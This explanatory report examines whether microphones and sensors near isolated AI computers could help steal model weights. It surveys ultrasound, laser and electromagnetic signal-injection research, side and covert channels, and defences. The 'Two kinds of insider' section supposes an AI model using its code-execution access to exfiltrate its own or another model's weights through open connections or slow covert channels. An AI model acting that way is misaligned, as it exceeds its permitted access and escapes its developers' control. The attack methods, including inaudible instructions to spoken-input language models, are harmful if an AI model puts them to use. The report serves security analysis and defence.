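# Peripheral devices in AI data centres and the theft of model weights

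## Model weights, isolated computers and the devices around them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, have good reason to keep the weights on computers with few or no connections to the outside world. Those computers share their racks and rooms with microphones, cameras, temperature sensors and other peripheral devices, meaning any device in or near a computer that senses, signals or communicates but does not do the main computation. Researchers have shown that ultrasound, laser light and electromagnetic signals can make some sensors report things that did not happen. Whether weights could leave an isolated computer through peripheral devices depends mostly on which way a signal travels and how much data it can carry.

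### What a thief would gain

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive to develop. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, and the report estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Prices have changed since 2024, but the imbalance between training and running costs remains. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of AI chips, a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible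 marginal cost, and for many providers the trained model is the entire product.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, worries more about misuse than about lost revenue. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that a developer can monitor how customers use a model only while it runs on the developer's machines. Anyone who has the weights can avoid that monitoring and also train away the model's refusals. Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one obsolete. Nevo agreed that this matters for competition between countries, though a theft might still bring years of advantage. It matters little for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

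Weights are also bulky, which favours the defender. Their size is the number of parameters (the individual learned values) multiplied by the bits needed to store each one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters in a compact four-bit format. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per parameter. At sixteen bits each, the same parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. In 2024, RAND's researchers put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow considerably. Compact formats counteract that growth, so a thief has less data to steal than the parameter count suggests.

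Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit, for their work, and they can carry it out of the building in their heads. A terabyte of weights is too much to memorise, so the weights have to leave as data, through a cable, on a drive or by some other physical means. This makes output limits, which cap how much data may leave a protected system in a given time, appealing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything.

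### Closing the network

The most drastic way to keep data in is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, defines the term a little more loosely in its glossary, as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and any logical connection between them is not automated. This definition allows a person to carry data across by hand. Isolated systems usually need someone to do so, because software requires security updates, training data has to come in and, as Nevo observed, a finished model has to come out.

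Frontier models already run on closed government networks. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, would place the weights of the most sensitive models in air-gapped subnetworks. Commercial services are harder to isolate because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour.

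An air gap also does not isolate a network completely. People usually carry data across on USB sticks, and malicious software can travel on the same sticks in both directions. RAND's researchers cited the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malicious software that had used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. All were suspected to be the work of states, and many operated for years before anyone noticed. Air-gapped networks can also be connected to the internet by mistake. One expert told RAND that on US classified networks that are tested for leaks, unintended communication with the internet occurred about 300 times a year. Nevo judged that an air gap makes an attacker's work much harder, because it replaces a continuous connection with occasional contact, but does not make a network impenetrable.

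### How a sensor works

None of those failures involves a sensor. Knowing a sensor's parts helps show what one could add. Engineers sort sensors into more than 350 categories by what they measure, but *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of sensor vulnerabilities, describes four main parts that modern sensors share. The transducer turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. In a MEMS microphone, the tiny silicon type found in most phones and laptops, that quantity is sound pressure. The signal is weak and noisy, so signal conditioning circuits amplify it, filter it and convert it into digital numbers. A communication interface passes the numbers to a computer, and a power supply keeps the other parts running.

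Ideally the voltage from the transducer follows the physical quantity in strict proportion. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, write this as

v(t) = α · s(t)

where s(t) is the physical signal at time t, v(t) is the voltage and α is a constant, the sensitivity of the sensor. Real components keep to this rule only within limits. A very strong signal drives them to their maximum output, where they stay however much stronger it gets. A signal of the wrong frequency can come out distorted into something that looks like a legitimate reading. Some components also react to forms of energy that nobody meant them to measure.

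A signal is in-band if it is of the physical type and within the range that the sensor was designed to detect, and out-of-band otherwise. For a microphone, in-band means audible sound, roughly 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. Ultrasound is out-of-band because its frequency is too high, a mismatch that Xiao and colleagues call out-of-range. Laser light is out-of-band because it is not sound, a mismatch they call cross-field. In published experiments, microphones have produced voice recordings in response to both.

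This definition excludes many ways to fool a sensor. Someone who plays a recorded voice to a microphone may deceive whoever is listening, but the microphone has measured the sound in the room correctly. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, exclude such tricks, along with heating a temperature sensor with an open flame, because the measured quantity really did change. They count only cases in which the digital value no longer matches the physical property. Cryptography can protect the numbers once they are digital, but it cannot authenticate the earlier step from physical quantity to voltage, so a false reading can still be sent over a secure link.

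### Signals in, data out

Signal injection makes a sensor report a false reading by sending it a physical signal it was not meant to register. It carries information from the physical world into a computer, while exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a system, carries information out. Yu and colleagues organise their survey around this difference, separating signal injection from information leakage, in which an attacker learns secrets from what a system unintentionally gives off.

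Injection attacks and weight theft also do different kinds of damage. Security engineers distinguish the integrity of data (whether it is correct) from its confidentiality (who can read it), and Xiao and colleagues apply the same distinction to sensors. An attack that makes a microphone register a voice when nobody spoke compromises integrity, while stealing weights compromises confidentiality. Even a successful injection attack does not by itself move or copy any weights.

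Injection can still be one step in a longer operation. If a system acts on a sensor's readings, a false reading can trigger that action, and the consequences depend on what the system has permission to do. When RAND's researchers rated methods of attack, they counted an attack as successful if it directly advanced the theft of weights, even if further steps had to follow. An injection experiment also shows that the device responds to signals nobody planned for, so a defender who knows only its specification does not know everything it can do.

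People sometimes confuse signals getting in with data getting out, partly because the two are physically linked. A wire that picks up stray electromagnetic signals can also radiate them, and Xiao and colleagues' cross-field category covers both. But an experiment in which a signal gets in does not measure whether data could get out, or at what rate, so that needs a separate test.

### Side channels and covert channels

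Data can leave a computer by unintended physical routes with or without help from someone inside. A side channel needs no such help. According to the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the attacker infers a secret from a computation's incidental effects, such as its running time, power consumption or electromagnetic emanations. An emanation is any sound, light, heat, radio or power variation that equipment gives off unintentionally. Nevo gives the example of RSA, a well-known encryption method. An efficient RSA program works through a secret number as a series of multiplications and squarings. The two operations draw different amounts of electricity, so the pattern of power use over time reveals the number. Governments knew of such leaks by the Second World War, four decades before the first unclassified paper on them, and the US rules for preventing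 them are called TEMPEST.

Peripheral devices can be used to eavesdrop. RAND's researchers cite a 2023 experiment by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad in which a phone's microphone picked up the sound of someone typing, and software worked out the password from the keystrokes. The microphone worked as its makers intended, and no injection took place.

According to RAND, many specialists consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, because the weights are too large and side channels too slow. Leaking an encryption key is more feasible because keys are much smaller. A typical modern key is 256 bits long, and the Kimi K3 files are nearly fifty billion times that size. An attacker who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, and researchers have recovered keys from electrical emanations measured outside the room. Side channels were, however, among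 the subjects on which the specialists' opinions differed most, and RAND's researchers warned that AI chips, being relatively new, may leak more than older hardware.

A covert channel needs a sender inside the system. NIST's *covert channel* entry describes two cooperating entities passing information in violation of a system's security policy, without exceeding the access that each is allowed. The sender may be authorised to read the data, in which case access controls, which govern who may read what, will not detect a violation. Researchers have used sound and radio to send data covertly out of air-gapped computers, at low data rates. All of these channels depend on software already running on the isolated machine. RAND's researchers describe them as exceptions and say that data taken from air-gapped networks typically leaves on a USB drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold all of Kimi K3's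 weights.

### Two kinds of insider

Since a covert channel needs a sender, the defender has to ask who or what could be one. An insider is someone or something with legitimate access to a system. Usually it is a person, an employee or a contractor, and the specialists whom RAND consulted disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Nevo illustrated the scale of it with a calculation. Suppose that a company gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is

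0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 98% is an assumption and not a measurement, and Nevo thought it generous: no head of a frontier laboratory, in Nevo's view, has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence. The practical lesson is to give fewer people access, and to arrange matters so that no single person can copy the weights alone.

The other kind of insider is an AI model. A model that writes and runs code on its developer's computers also has legitimate access, and it might use that access to try to remove its own weights or those of another model. It cannot carry out a drive itself, so anything it sends has to leave through a connection that people have left open, with a person who carries it out, or through a device that the computer controls. Slow channels that use sound or radio are therefore more relevant to a model than to an employee, who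 can pocket a drive and has little use for them.

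## Ultrasound that microphones hear as speech: DolphinAttack

The best-known demonstration of signal injection used ultrasound, sound too high-pitched for people to hear. Security researchers could already garble a spoken command so that a phone's speech recognition understood it but a listener did not, though anyone nearby would still notice a strange noise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) at Zhejiang University in China asked in *DolphinAttack* whether a completely inaudible command could still work, and whether a series of them could compromise a device without its owner noticing.

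Ultrasonic commands seemed likely to fail for several reasons. Voice-controlled devices contain a filter meant to remove sound above the audible range, and any ultrasound that got past it would not resemble speech. Many assistants also ignore commands until they detect a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri", which some accept only in the owner's voice.

### The squared term

Microphones, and the amplifiers behind them, are slightly nonlinear, which means that their output is not quite proportional to their input. Xiao and colleagues write the response as a series that begins

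y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

where x is the incoming signal, y is the output, a₀ is a constant offset and a₁ is the ordinary amplification. The last term adds a small amount of the signal multiplied by itself. Later terms are usually too weak to matter.

Squaring a signal creates frequencies that it did not contain. If the signal consists of two tones, its square includes tones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. Both tones can be far too high to hear while their difference falls within the range of the human voice. The difference tone then exists as a voltage inside the device, although no such sound was ever in the room.

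The filter comes after the microphone and the amplifier, so the difference tone is already at an ordinary speech frequency when it arrives, and it passes through. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect in a MEMS microphone and in one of the older electret type, taken from a headphone. Speech is a mixture of many tones, so they also checked whether a whole word would survive. On a standard measure of distortion, where speech recognition typically tolerates scores below 8, the word "Hey" scored 7.6 after arriving as ultrasound, just within that limit, and 3.1 when played aloud. In the lecture slides *Protecting Health Care and Cyberphysical Systems*, Fu and Long (2024) make the general point that a microphone measures an electrical potential, which is "not necessarily sound".

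### What the assistants accepted

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models with seven speech recognition systems, including Apple's Siri, Google Now, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. Most of the devices were phones, tablets and laptops, but they also tested an Apple Watch, an Amazon Echo smart speaker and an Audi car. They assumed an attacker who could study an identical device beforehand and bring a speaker close to the target, but could not touch the target, install software on it or ask its owner to do anything.

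The researchers ran two tests. In one, an inaudible wake phrase had to activate a dormant assistant. In the other, they woke the assistant by hand and then sent an inaudible command, which counted as a success only if the assistant recognised every word. The commands told phones to dial a number, an iPad to start a FaceTime call, a MacBook to open a website, a Windows laptop to switch to airplane mode and the Echo to open the back door.

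Nearly all of them worked, at maximum distances of 2 to 175 centimetres. The Echo responded to both the wake word and the command at 165 centimetres. An iPhone 4s accepted a command from up to 175 centimetres away and an iPhone 6s from only up to 4, though both ran Siri. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the microphones and circuits. Consistent with this, two iPhone SEs with the same specification gave similar results.

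Siri's voice recognition offered limited protection. After training it on one synthetic voice, the researchers tried the wake phrase in 89 others, and 35 activated Siri. All 89 could give a command once Siri was awake, because it checked the speaker's identity only at the wake phrase.

The attack failed most clearly on the iPhone 6 Plus, which woke at 2 centimetres but never recognised a command. This contradicts the paper's statement that the commands worked on all the tested hardware. Street noise also reduced success. An Apple Watch accepted the command to turn on airplane mode every time with recorded office sounds in the background, but only 30% of the time with recorded street sounds. The shorter "Hey Siri" still worked in 90% of attempts with the street sounds. Longer commands fail more often because a single misheard word can make the whole command fail.

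### Greater distances and solid surfaces

In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) independently attacked an Android phone from more than three metres away and an Echo from more than two. According to Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in another paper called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, the extra range made the attack partly audible. Loudspeakers, like microphones, are nonlinear, so a stronger transmission produces an audible version of the command at the loudspeaker.

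Roy and colleagues redesigned the transmitter to keep this leakage below the threshold of hearing. They sent 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to smartphones. On average, the wake word worked half the time at 24 feet (about 7 metres), and the longest range, with a Samsung phone, was 30 feet. Attacks from outside a house succeeded through open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed. The researchers did not settle whether a stronger signal would get through.

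Ultrasound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent commands through tabletops to 17 phones and succeeded with 15. On metal the commands carried 30 feet, the length of the longest sheet the researchers could buy. On fibreboard they carried no more than 50 centimetres, and on a plastic table they did not work. Paper and most coverings made little difference, but one two-layer tablecloth blocked every attempt. The two phones on which the attack failed had curved backs. It still failed on one of them after the researchers installed the same operating system as on a vulnerable phone, so they concluded that the phone's body was probably damping the signal.

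Comparing this study with DolphinAttack shows that testing a device by one route reveals little about how it responds to another. The iPhone 6 Plus rejected every command sent through the air but accepted commands sent through a table, while the Echo, one of the easiest devices to reach through the air, did not respond through a table.

Yan and colleagues also got information out by having a phone's assistant read a text message aloud at low volume while a hidden microphone picked up the one-time passcode in it. The false reading led to a loss of confidentiality only because the assistant had permission to read messages. Speech is also a very slow way to move data. At three digits a second, reading out the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take about 40,000 years.

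Phones were still vulnerable in 2025. The tabletop method distorts the command over distance because different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compensated for this and activated the assistants on six smartphones with a median success rate above 89.8%.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and gave the iPhone 6 Plus as an example, but the newer iPhone 7 Plus in the same study accepted ultrasonic commands at 18 centimetres. Better microphones in new phones also cannot protect devices already in use. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) add in *MetaGuardian* that the relevant circuits are usually inside closed chips that only the manufacturer can alter.

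Their alternative is a small 3D-printed cover that filters out ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. It needs no power and no access to the device's software. In Ning and colleagues' controlled tests on nine devices, it stopped every case of three ultrasonic attacks within the distances at which earlier studies had found them effective. The cover's opaque resin also blocks laser light.

Liu and colleagues instead have the phone's speaker continuously play an inaudible signal that stops the assistant from recognising ultrasonic commands but leaves ordinary speech usable. The signal blocked more than 98% of attempts across three types of attack.

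Other defences look for evidence of an attack in the recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 10 recordings to distinguish commands that had arrived as ultrasound from ordinary ones. It then classified 14 other recordings correctly. Only seven of those 14 were attacks, and a detector that misses one attack in four would still catch all seven about 13% of the time. All the recordings were also of the same phrase in synthetic voices.

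Roy and colleagues had much better evidence, with seven hours of attack recordings and five of genuine speech. Their detector relies on a side effect of the squared term, which recreates the voice but also multiplies the voice signal by itself. This leaves faint energy below 50 hertz, where human speech has almost none, and that energy rises and falls in step with the voice. An attacker can add noise to hide the pattern, but the noise raises the energy in the same low band, which also reveals the attack. The detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Very loud background noise increased the false alarms. The researchers could not rule out attacks that would evade the detector, and it works only for voice signals.

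Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, so its strength differs more between the microphones of one device. A detector called EarArray uses this difference to recognise inaudible commands. According to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), EarArray detected 99% of them and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. Roy and colleagues had tried a similar approach and abandoned it, because an attacker with two sources could even out the difference and many devices have only one or two microphones.

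These success rates may not hold on other equipment. Yan and colleagues found no significant trace of their tabletop attack in the frequency band where the DolphinAttack study had found one. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes detectors of this kind as unstable across microphones. Liu and colleagues also point out that an alert may come after the assistant has carried out the command. A manufacturer could make the assistant wait for the check, but outside developers often cannot, because many commercial smart speakers restrict access to the audio.

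### Why the assistant matters

A voice-controlled device captures sound, converts it to text and executes the command. Ultrasound falsifies only the captured sound. The assistant then makes the phone call or opens the website, using permissions that its owner has granted. The attack works because the software treats any command the microphone picks up as coming from someone entitled to give it.

Settings can therefore stop the attack even though the microphone still converts ultrasound into speech. Yan and colleagues noted that owners of Android phones could prevent Google's assistant from giving out personal information while the phone was locked with a PIN, pattern or password. Owners of recent Android phones and iPhones could also disable the assistant on the lock screen, which blocked the attack as long as the phone stayed locked.

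A microphone that only measures the noise level in a room, or only feeds a recording, can register a false voice in the same way. The output will be wrong and may mislead a person who relies on it, but no program will carry out the injected command. The risk therefore depends on which program receives the microphone's output and what that program is allowed to do. A software update can change both without any change to the microphone. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) extends inaudible injection from voice assistants to large language models that take spoken input, where the instructions can be much longer than a typical voice command.

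## Laser light that microphones register as sound: Light Commands

Ultrasound fades quickly in air, and a closed window stopped it in tests by Roy and colleagues. Light travels much farther and passes through glass. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reported that microphones also respond to light. The team, from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and the University of Michigan, wanted to know whether someone outside a building could command a voice-controlled device inside it.

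A recording of speech is a voltage that rises and falls. The researchers varied the brightness of a laser beam in the same pattern and aimed it at the opening of a MEMS microphone, and the microphone's output followed the brightness. A test tone came out without noticeable distortion, and the microphone responded across the whole audible range, so light could carry any speech. Red and blue light worked about equally well, and a larger electret microphone also responded. In Xiao and colleagues' terms, the light is a cross-field signal.

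### From a corridor to a bell tower

The researchers tested 17 products: ten smart speakers, three phones, a tablet, a security camera, a television streaming box and a thermostat. They used four commands, which asked for the time, set the volume to zero, ordered a laser pointer and opened a garage door. A device passed a test only if it recognised every word of all four commands three times in a row. All 17 devices passed at close range under ideal conditions.

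The team tested range with a weaker and a stronger beam in two corridors. With the weaker beam, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus passed at 110 metres, the full length of the longer corridor. For safety, the researchers confined the stronger beam to a 50-metre corridor, where 11 of the 17 devices passed at the far end. These figures are minimum ranges, because the length of the corridors limited the tests. Phones and tablets were much harder to reach. An iPad passed at 20 metres, an iPhone XR at 10, and a Samsung Galaxy S9 and a Google Pixel 2 at 5.

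Success rates fell sharply near the limit of a device's range. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. The amount of light needed depended on the software as well as the microphone. Facebook's Portal Mini speaker could run either Amazon's assistant or Facebook's own, and it needed six times as much light with Facebook's as with Amazon's, even though both used the same microphone.

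The corridor tests were artificial in that the researchers had turned each microphone to face the beam. In a more realistic test, they stood a Google Home upright on the windowsill of a fourth-floor office and aimed the laser from a bell tower 75 metres away. The speaker accepted the command even though the beam passed through a closed double-pane window and wind was shaking the laser. This was a single demonstration, at night, on the most sensitive device in the study, but it shows that a closed window can fail to stop the attack.

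All of these results required a clear line of sight to the microphone, because opaque obstacles block light even when they let sound through. The beam also has to stay on a very small opening, which is feasible with a speaker that sits in one place for months but difficult with a phone that its owner carries around. The thin cloth over the Home Mini's microphones did not stop the attack. Sugawara and colleagues thought that a thick fabric cover might prevent it altogether, but did not test this.

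### Heat, air and electric current

Cyr, Sugawara and Fu wrote in *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones* that the study had offered "only passing conjectures" about the physical cause. A MEMS microphone has a small hole, the sound port, that leads to a diaphragm about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Sound moves the diaphragm, and a chip next to it converts the movement into a voltage. When the researchers opened one microphone and lit its parts separately, light on the chip produced the strongest signal. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy eliminated that signal, but light on the diaphragm still produced another, so at least two effects were involved.

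Benjamin Cyr, a member of the original team, worked out their shares. Cyr (2023), in *Characterizing Laser Signal Injection*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, considers three explanations. Light warms the diaphragm, and because its materials expand by different amounts, it bends. The warm diaphragm also heats the air behind it, which expands and pushes on the diaphragm. Light that reaches the chip frees electrons in the silicon, and the circuits treat the resulting current as a signal from the diaphragm. The thesis adds the three together:

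V ≈ G₁ (w₁ + w₂) + G₂ I

where V is the output voltage, w₁ is the movement of the diaphragm from bending, w₂ is its movement from heated air, I is the current in the chip, and G₁ and G₂ are constants that depend on the microphone's design.

Only V can be measured from outside, so Cyr removed the other terms one at a time. The first step was to use infrared light with a wavelength long enough that its photons carry too little energy to free electrons in silicon. This light still heats the diaphragm, but I is zero. Cyr then used a vacuum chamber to lower the air pressure to a tenth of normal. The push from heated air is proportional to the pressure, so most of the remaining signal came from the diaphragm bending. Letting the air back in showed how much the air contributed, and switching to light that does free electrons showed how much the chip contributed.

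Cyr applied this procedure to eight commercial microphones. All eight diaphragms bent measurably, but in seven the heated air had a much larger effect. The eighth, a Knowles model, responded almost entirely through bending. The three microphones with digital outputs were also affected, because the false signal arises before the microphone turns its measurement into numbers.

Which effect dominates depends on the colour of the light. Cyr (2021) had named heat-driven effects as the dominant factor. *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals* (Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account, confirms this for blue light, under which heated air dominated in seven of the eight microphones. Near-infrared light passes through thin silicon diaphragms and reaches the chip, where the current it generated produced signals 2 to 100 times stronger than the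 heat-driven ones in six of the eight. The other two had diaphragms made mainly of aluminium nitride, which probably blocked the light.

Seven of the eight chips had an opaque coating to protect them from the environment, but in most cases it did not block the infrared. In two microphones, the current was strong enough to silence the output until a few seconds after the laser was switched off. Light can therefore suppress a real sound as well as add a false one, which matters if a microphone is used to trigger an alarm.

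Cyr and colleagues also compared two samples of each model and found only small differences, so a manufacturer that tests one unit learns a good deal about the rest. Based on the physics, they suggest that other sensors with an opening to the air, such as pressure and humidity sensors, could be vulnerable for the same reasons, but they did not test this.

### False gestures and false breathing

Like voice assistants, acoustic sensing software acts on a microphone's output. The device plays a sound too high to hear and analyses the echoes to detect a hand gesture or the movement of a sleeper's chest. Engineers have considered acoustic sensing safe from remote interference because ultrasound fades quickly with distance. In *From One Form of Energy to Another*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), who are not the DolphinAttack team, investigated whether laser light could interfere with it remotely.

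Attacking a sensing system is harder than injecting speech. An assistant will accept a command at any moment, but a sensing system relies on echoes of its own signal, which a distant attacker cannot observe. The researchers rebuilt three published systems on phones, two that recognise gestures and one that monitors breathing. They tried both to make each system fail and to make it report something specific that had not happened. Ten volunteers performed six gestures, and an Apple Watch measured the true breathing rates.

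A laser 10 metres away cut the accuracy of the two gesture systems from 95% and 97% to 8% and 9%. Random guessing among six gestures would have scored about 17%, so the interference steered the systems away from the right answer. When the researchers tried to make the systems report a chosen gesture, they succeeded in 96% and 98% of attempts. Interference also raised the breathing monitor's median error from about 0.25 to 2.8 breaths per minute, and could make the monitor report the steady breathing of a person who was not there.

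The success rate averaged 96.1% across the tasks even at 50 metres, and 93.56% when the laser was fired through a double-layer window from a neighbouring building about 20 metres away. It was at least 95% when the beam arrived within 30 degrees of straight on, but fell to 62% at 50 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often a line of sight exists in ordinary use. Without mentioning attacks, they asked 20 people in an office with normal windows to put their phones where they usually would. Six of the phones had microphones in clear view from outside, on the same floor. The researchers expect that more would be visible from other floors and buildings, but they did not check.

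The three systems were reconstructions of research prototypes, so the success rates may not apply to commercial products with acoustic sensing. The paper's explanation also needs correcting. It cites Cyr's 2021 work as evidence that heat-driven effects dominate, but many of the paper's own tests used near-infrared light, for which the 2025 measurements found the chip current stronger than those effects in most microphones. A manufacturer that relied on the paper's explanation might redesign the diaphragm and leave the chip exposed to light.

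### Defences in the device

The most general protection is to keep light out of the sound port. An opaque barrier can block the straight path while sound bends around it, and it works against all three physical effects if it stops every wavelength, including infrared. Sugawara and colleagues found suitable microphone designs in the engineering literature, most of them meant to protect against sudden changes in pressure. Such barriers often block sound too, which makes the microphone less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues consider covers impractical for compact commercial devices, although the small resin cover that Ning and colleagues built against ultrasound also blocks laser light. Blocking the straight path may not be enough, because Cyr and colleagues cite other work in which reflected laser light still produced a signal in phones.

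Different changes to the microphone package address different effects. A better coating on the chip reduces the current but not the heating. A diaphragm with the same properties throughout its thickness bends less when it warms up. Heated air is the hardest effect to address, because the diaphragm must touch the air for the microphone to work. A larger air space behind the diaphragm weakens this effect but also changes how the microphone responds to real sound. A small light or temperature sensor in the package could at least detect an attack. All of these changes require an expensive redesign.

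Light Commands proposes a defence that compares the signals from a device's microphones, though the researchers did not build it. It could work because sound in a room reaches all the microphones, while a narrow beam reaches only one, and it could need only a software update. Every product in the study had more than one microphone, yet all of them obeyed a command that arrived at a single port, so none was making this comparison effectively. The defence fails if the light covers all the ports, which the researchers achieved with a wide beam at about 10 metres.

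Software can also look for traces of injection in the signal. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to tell clean recordings from ones with injected signals. Given one of each, it would rank the injected recording as more suspicious about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also suggest that sensing systems vary their signals at random, which would make a convincing false echo harder to produce but could make the sensing less accurate.

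Authentication limits what a false command can do without changing the microphone. A device can ask for a PIN before it unlocks a door, or ask a random question that an attacker behind a closed window cannot hear. The extra step makes the device less convenient, and the protection depends on how well each manufacturer implements it. One popular smart lock set no limit on wrong guesses, so a program that spoke every four-digit code would open the door within 36 hours. A garage door opener asked for no code at all. The four phones and tablets checked the speaker's voice only at the wake phrase, and a synthetic voice passed that check on all of them. Authentication also does not protect a microphone that takes no commands.

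### Rooms without windows

A windowless room removes the line of sight from outside. Opaque walls block light of every colour, so they protect any microphone in the room, whatever software it feeds. The defender does not need to find every microphone or know which microphone models have a well-coated chip, which is a considerable advantage in a room full of equipment from many suppliers. In a building designed without windows, this protection costs nothing to maintain, and government rules for secure rooms already discourage windows.

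The absence of windows also prevents an older form of eavesdropping, which Sugawara and colleagues mention because it could reveal a spoken PIN. The eavesdropper reflects a laser off a window pane to pick up the vibrations that speech causes in the glass.

Walls do not protect a microphone from a light source that is already inside. An employee, contractor or visitor with a line of sight to the microphone is better placed than an attacker in a bell tower, and is within the range at which every device in the study accepted commands. An open door or an internal glass partition can also provide a line of sight. Protection against light in a windowless room therefore depends on who may enter and what they may carry.

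## Electromagnetic signals in sensor wiring: from Ghost Talk to 2026

Opaque walls stop light, but many let radio waves through, and every equipped room has wires running into it. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) investigated in *Ghost Talk* whether someone could falsify a sensor's readings through its wiring alone. The team of computer scientists and physicians tested medical devices that monitor the heart and consumer devices with microphones.

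### False heartbeats and false voices

An electrocardiogram machine records the heart's electrical activity through wires attached to the skin. The researchers connected one to a simulator that imitated a patient in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and life-threatening rhythm. When they applied interference, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. Two of the wires hung loose within 5 centimetres of the antenna, which made the attack easier.

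The team then tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. These devices stimulate the heart when they detect no beat, so a false beat can make them withhold a pulse that the patient needs. A defibrillator also delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, so a false rhythm can trigger an unnecessary shock. In open air, all four devices withheld pacing, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. One defibrillator delivered a shock at 1.67 metres, and the other two delivered none.

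The results were very different in conditions closer to a human body. When the researchers submerged the devices in salt water, none of them stopped pacing. With only the tips of the wires in the water, the two devices they tested responded at 3 and 5 centimetres. One device implanted in a synthetic human body responded at up to 8 centimetres. Foo Kune and colleagues concluded that there was no urgent risk to public health.

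Microphones were easier to reach. The team injected tones, music and speech into webcams and a Bluetooth headset, with a maximum range of 1 to 2 metres. The injected signal averaged 0.72 on a standard speech intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for the same signal played aloud. The researchers attribute the difference to the microphone's moving parts, which the injected signal bypasses. During a call to a bank's automated service, the team injected keypad tones to enter a card number and postcode, which gave access to the card's account information. Replacing a person's voice was harder. When the team injected a poem reading into a call, the real speaker remained audible in the background. They calculated that stronger equipment could reach more than 50 metres, but did not test this.

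### Why a wire acts as an antenna

Radio waves induce a voltage in any conductor they meet, so the wire between a sensor and its amplifier acts as an unintended antenna. The induced voltage is typically a few thousandths of a volt, which rarely matters to a digital circuit. A chip that runs on 2 volts, for example, might read anything above 1 volt as a one and anything below as a zero. But a microphone's signal is only about a thousandth of a volt before amplification, so interference can be stronger than the real signal when both reach the amplifier.

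How well a wire picks up a particular radio signal depends on its length and on the components at either end. In the headset, the wire's length accurately predicted which signals it would pick up. In a sensor board that the team had fitted with longer wires, the estimate based on length was wrong by a factor of about six. A manufacturer therefore cannot judge a product's susceptibility from the wiring diagram alone and has to measure it.

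The picked-up signal usually oscillates far too fast to pass for speech, but later stages of the circuit can produce a slower signal from it. In an amplifier, the squared term that turns ultrasound into speech can do the same to a radio signal. The converter that digitises the voltage can have a similar effect because it measures only at intervals. If the intervals are too long, a fast oscillation can look like a slow one or even a constant value, much as the spokes of a turning wheel can seem to stand still on film. As with ultrasound, a filter further along then lets the false signal through.

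### PowerRadio and shared wiring

*Ghost Talk* sent signals through the air, while *PowerRadio* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sent them through the ground wires that connect electrical equipment to earth for safety. Inside a device, the ground wire often runs alongside the wire that carries the sensor's analogue signal, and interference can pass from one to the other without direct contact. An attacker does not need to see or approach the sensor, but does need access to the same ground wiring, for example through an outdoor socket.

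The researchers tested 17 sensors in nine categories, including light, distance, vibration, motion and water sensors, and all gave false readings. A motion sensor and a vibration sensor reported events that had not happened, and a rotary encoder, which measures how a shaft turns, gave a reading seven times too high. The errors were much smaller for a light sensor (10%) and one microphone (9%).

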